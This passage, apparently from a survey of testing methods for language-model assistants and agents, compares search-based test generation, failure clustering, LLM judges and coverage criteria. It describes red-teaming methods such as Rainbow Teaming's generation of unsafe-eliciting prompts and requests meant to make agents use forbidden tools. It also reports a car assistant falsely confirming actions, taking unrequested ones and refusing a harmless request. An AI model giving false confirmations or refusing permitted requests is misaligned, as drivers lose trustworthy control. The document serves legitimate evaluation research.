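The baselines were random search and 4-wise testing, which is meant to include every combination of values for any four features. The table shows the published failure counts for two-hour runs, averaged over the language models.

| System | STELLAR | Uniform variant | Greedy variant | 4-wise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 207 | 115 | 120 | 83 | 77 |
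| NaviQA, open-source | 136 | 89 | 91 | 48 | 50 |
| NaviQA, BMW | 196 | 143 | 147 | 122 | 125 |
| CarQA, open-source | 90 | 56 | 50 | 57 | 25 |

According to the paper's abstract, all the guided searches found substantially more failures than both baselines in nearly all configurations. This overstates the diversified variants' results, since 4-wise testing found more failures than either of them in four of the six CarQA configurations. On BMW's car-control prototype, the uniform variant found 149 failures, the greedy variant 147, random search 144 and 4-wise testing 138. According to the paper's conclusion, diversified and undiversified search also found comparable numbers of failures, but in the table the greedy variant found 25% to 45% fewer than STELLAR.

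The 4-wise baseline probably never reached its coverage target on NaviQA. Venue type, cuisine, payment method and rating alone have 7 × 14 × 5 × 5 = 2,450 combinations. Ruling out cuisines for places such as museums lowers this number, but probably not to 900.

To compare the variety of failures that each method found, the researchers pooled and clustered all the failures, as in the *SimFusion* experiment, and measured the share of clusters that each method reached.

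| System | STELLAR | Uniform variant | Greedy variant | 4-wise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 50% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| NaviQA, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| NaviQA, BMW | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| CarQA, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| CarQA, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 73% | 78% |

The greedy variant covered more clusters than STELLAR on every system. With each system weighted equally, it tied with random search on average, but random search was ahead on SafeQA and the open-source CarQA. With each of the 18 configurations weighted equally, random search leads by 75.8% to 74.5%. Random search also covered the parking failures better than NSGA-II did.

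ASTRAL, which ran only on SafeQA, covered 48% of the clusters and found 82 failures on average. So maximising coverage of the feature combinations found about as many failures as random search, but fewer kinds of failure. ASTRAL used a smaller set of features, which may explain part of the difference.

### What counts as a kind of failure

The cluster percentages depend on how the researchers treated the pooled failures:

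1. Convert each request and its response into an embedding.
2. Merge the most similar failures step by step, and choose the number of clusters that separates them best.
3. Draw the same number of failures from every method, equal to the smallest number that any method found.
4. Count the clusters in each sample, and average over 20 draws.

Equal samples stop a method from scoring well just because it found more failures, but the percentages then measure the variety in a sample, not the number of kinds found in the whole run. Suppose method A finds 50 failures, five of each of ten kinds. Method B finds 200, with 155 of one kind and five of each of the other nine. Both have found all ten kinds, but a sample of 50 from B contains only about eight on average. The result that diversified search finds fewer failures but more kinds therefore holds for samples of equal size. A tester who keeps every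 failure might get as many kinds from STELLAR.

The counting method can change the comparison considerably. For GPT-4o on SafeQA, Sorokin and colleagues originally reported 93% for both STELLAR and random search. Their later paper reports 58% for STELLAR and 76% for random search. The original version clustered only the requests, used a different algorithm and didn't equalise the samples. The researchers also repeated the runs, so the change in method may not account for the whole difference.

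Coarse clustering can also hide differences between methods. On BMW's car-control prototype, all five methods reached 95% or 96% coverage, much as any test set would cover all the traffic scenes if they were grouped into a few broad classes.

The same small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, measures distance from the archive during the search and later helps define the clusters used in the evaluation. The diversified variants, unlike random search, are therefore partly optimising the measure that scores them. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that sentence embeddings are sensitive to the choice of model. In its benchmark, measures based directly on distances were among the weakest.

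A different embedding model may not solve the problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared solutions to mathematical problems using four embedding models. With all four, the distance between embeddings reflected coarse surface differences but didn't reliably show whether two solutions took different approaches.

In two CarQA failures, the assistant gave identical replies but failed in different ways. Both times, it said that it had set the climate control, turned off a seat heater, closed the windows and switched off the headlights. In one case, the driver hadn't mentioned the windows or headlights, so the assistant had taken unwanted actions. In the other, the driver had asked for the headlights to be switched off but they stayed on, so the assistant had given a false confirmation.

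To find such differences, the researchers had a language model summarise each failure, including what had changed in the car, and clustered the summaries together with the original data. A BMW expert then looked at 20 tests per cluster and merged related clusters into six types. The most common type was ignoring part of a request, and the rarest was refusing a harmless request, possibly because the driver had said "kill the fan". For BMW's navigation assistant, a similar analysis of STELLAR's results gave nine types, including two that the expert hadn't seen in earlier testing. This review process is slow, but it produces categories that engineers can act on.

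Other researchers avoid comparing texts. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which language models fail on them, and found that this pattern of failures is more informative about kinds of failure than the wording of the task. *RACC* (2026) measures how well safety tests cover the directions in a model's internal activity that represent safety concepts. It is meant to be more practical for large models than neuron coverage.

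### When the oracle is a language model

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judged the responses. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.79 on SafeQA, 0.71 on NaviQA and 0.96 on CarQA. Ten BMW participants also rated 30 navigation responses, and they agreed well with each other on whether a response was relevant but less on whether it was direct.

For NaviQA, the judge's ratings give a score of

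$$f_1 = 0.55\,R + 0.30\,D + 0.15\,P,$$

where $R$ is relevance, $D$ directness and $P$ whether the response offers a next step, each from 0 to 1. A test fails if $f_1$ is below 0.75. A fully relevant answer that is a little wordy ($D = 0.5$) and offers no next step scores 0.70, so it counts as a failure, just like sending someone who wanted Italian food to a Chinese restaurant. A second score compares the recommended venue with the request, and in CarQA it compares the final state of the car with the requested one. These checks depend much less on a judge's opinion.

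A fairly good judge can still produce mostly false failures when real ones are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are bad, and the judge catches 80% of them but also rejects 5% of the good ones. It reports about 88 failures, more than half of which are false. A guided search can make this worse by seeking out requests that the judge misjudges. If the false failures differ from the real ones, they may form separate clusters and raise the apparent number of kinds of failure.

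*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,442 samples that people had verified. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their errors inflated the reported success of attacks. In SafeQA, GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and decided afterwards which tests had failed, so its final decisions weren't independent of the search, even though it used a different prompt for each job.

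### Rainbow Teaming and full grids

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Its grid had ten categories of risk on one axis and ten styles of attack on the other. MAP-Elites changes a test and then checks which cell it belongs to, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and asks a language model to rewrite an existing prompt to fit it. The new prompt replaces the one already in that cell if a judge finds that it drew the less safe response.

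Telling the rewriting model which cell to aim for makes empty cells easier to fill, but a prompt's place on the grid then depends on that instruction. The program also rejects rewrites that share too much wording with the original. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search had reused effective prompts in several cells, so the 100 filled cells did not contain 100 different tests.

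The method was also used to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, on a grid of topic, question word and length. It filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% for questions written from scratch. In a third application, cybersecurity, an automated judge counted every prompt in the grid as successful, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94%.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell and collected 10,418 different prompts against one model, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) tracks how coverage of its grid grows over 15,000 rounds. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which tests models that grade steps of reasoning, warns against overinterpreting such figures, since its coverage is the share of 25 cells with at least one successful attack, not the share of all possible attacks in natural language.

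### Agents that use tools

An agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Its developers declare which tools it may use, so testers have a list to cover. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, give the example of an airline's customer service with three agents and two tools:

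| What the tests must show | Number |
|---|---|
| Each agent takes part | 3 |
| Each agent uses the tools it is allowed to use | 2 |
| Each ban on an agent using a tool comes into play | 4 |
| Each agent hands over to the others as declared | 4 |

Coverage is the share of these 13 items that at least one test has shown. A ban counts as shown only if the record contains a refusal, a blocked call or some other sign that the ban mattered. A record in which the agent just never used the tool isn't enough.

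A language model writes a request for each item. If the run doesn't show the expected behaviour, the model tries again, up to five attempts in all. In one program, the aim was to make an assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking colleague. The assistant answered the first three requests itself, and handed over only when the model, on its fourth attempt, asked to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish.

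Across ten programs with 403 items, the generated requests triggered 45 of 65 allowed tool uses. (The abstract gives 54 of 75, which doesn't match the paper's list.) Requests designed to get agents to use forbidden tools succeeded in 23 of 248 cases. Those 23 are faults, so a lower number is better. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each experiment once, with one small model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

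Such lists show whether an agent used a tool, but not how. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the tests used, and points out that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. It therefore also reports figures for paths, states, boundary cases and models.

Testers can also measure coverage of the ordinary code around the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) does this for a driver-assistance agent, using scripted answers in place of the model for part of the conversation to reach a chosen situation. Such a test can show that the code handles an answer, but not that the real model would ever give it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the tests of existing agent projects. Of 165 decisions in the code that handles tool calls, the tests covered every outcome for 63 and no outcome for 64. Other kinds of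 code that depend on the model's output had even lower rates of full coverage.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, define kinds of failure by what would prevent them, so two failures with very different wording are the same kind if one rule stops both. They derive a rule for the agent from each unsafe case in an existing set of tests, then greedily select a small set of rules that prevents all the cases. They generate new tests and add the selected rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. A test that still leads to unsafe behaviour after the last rule is added counts as uncovered.

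With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and a set of email tools, 56% of the new tests were uncovered, compared with 32% of tests from a simpler generator. The result depends on the agent as well as on the existing tests. With travel tools, 46% of the new tests were uncovered for Qwen3-32B and only 8% for GPT-5, probably because GPT-5 is better at applying a rule to situations that the rule doesn't mention. When Chen and colleagues switched to another judge, the figures also changed, from 56% to 46% for the email tools and from 38% to 44% for a set of banking tools.
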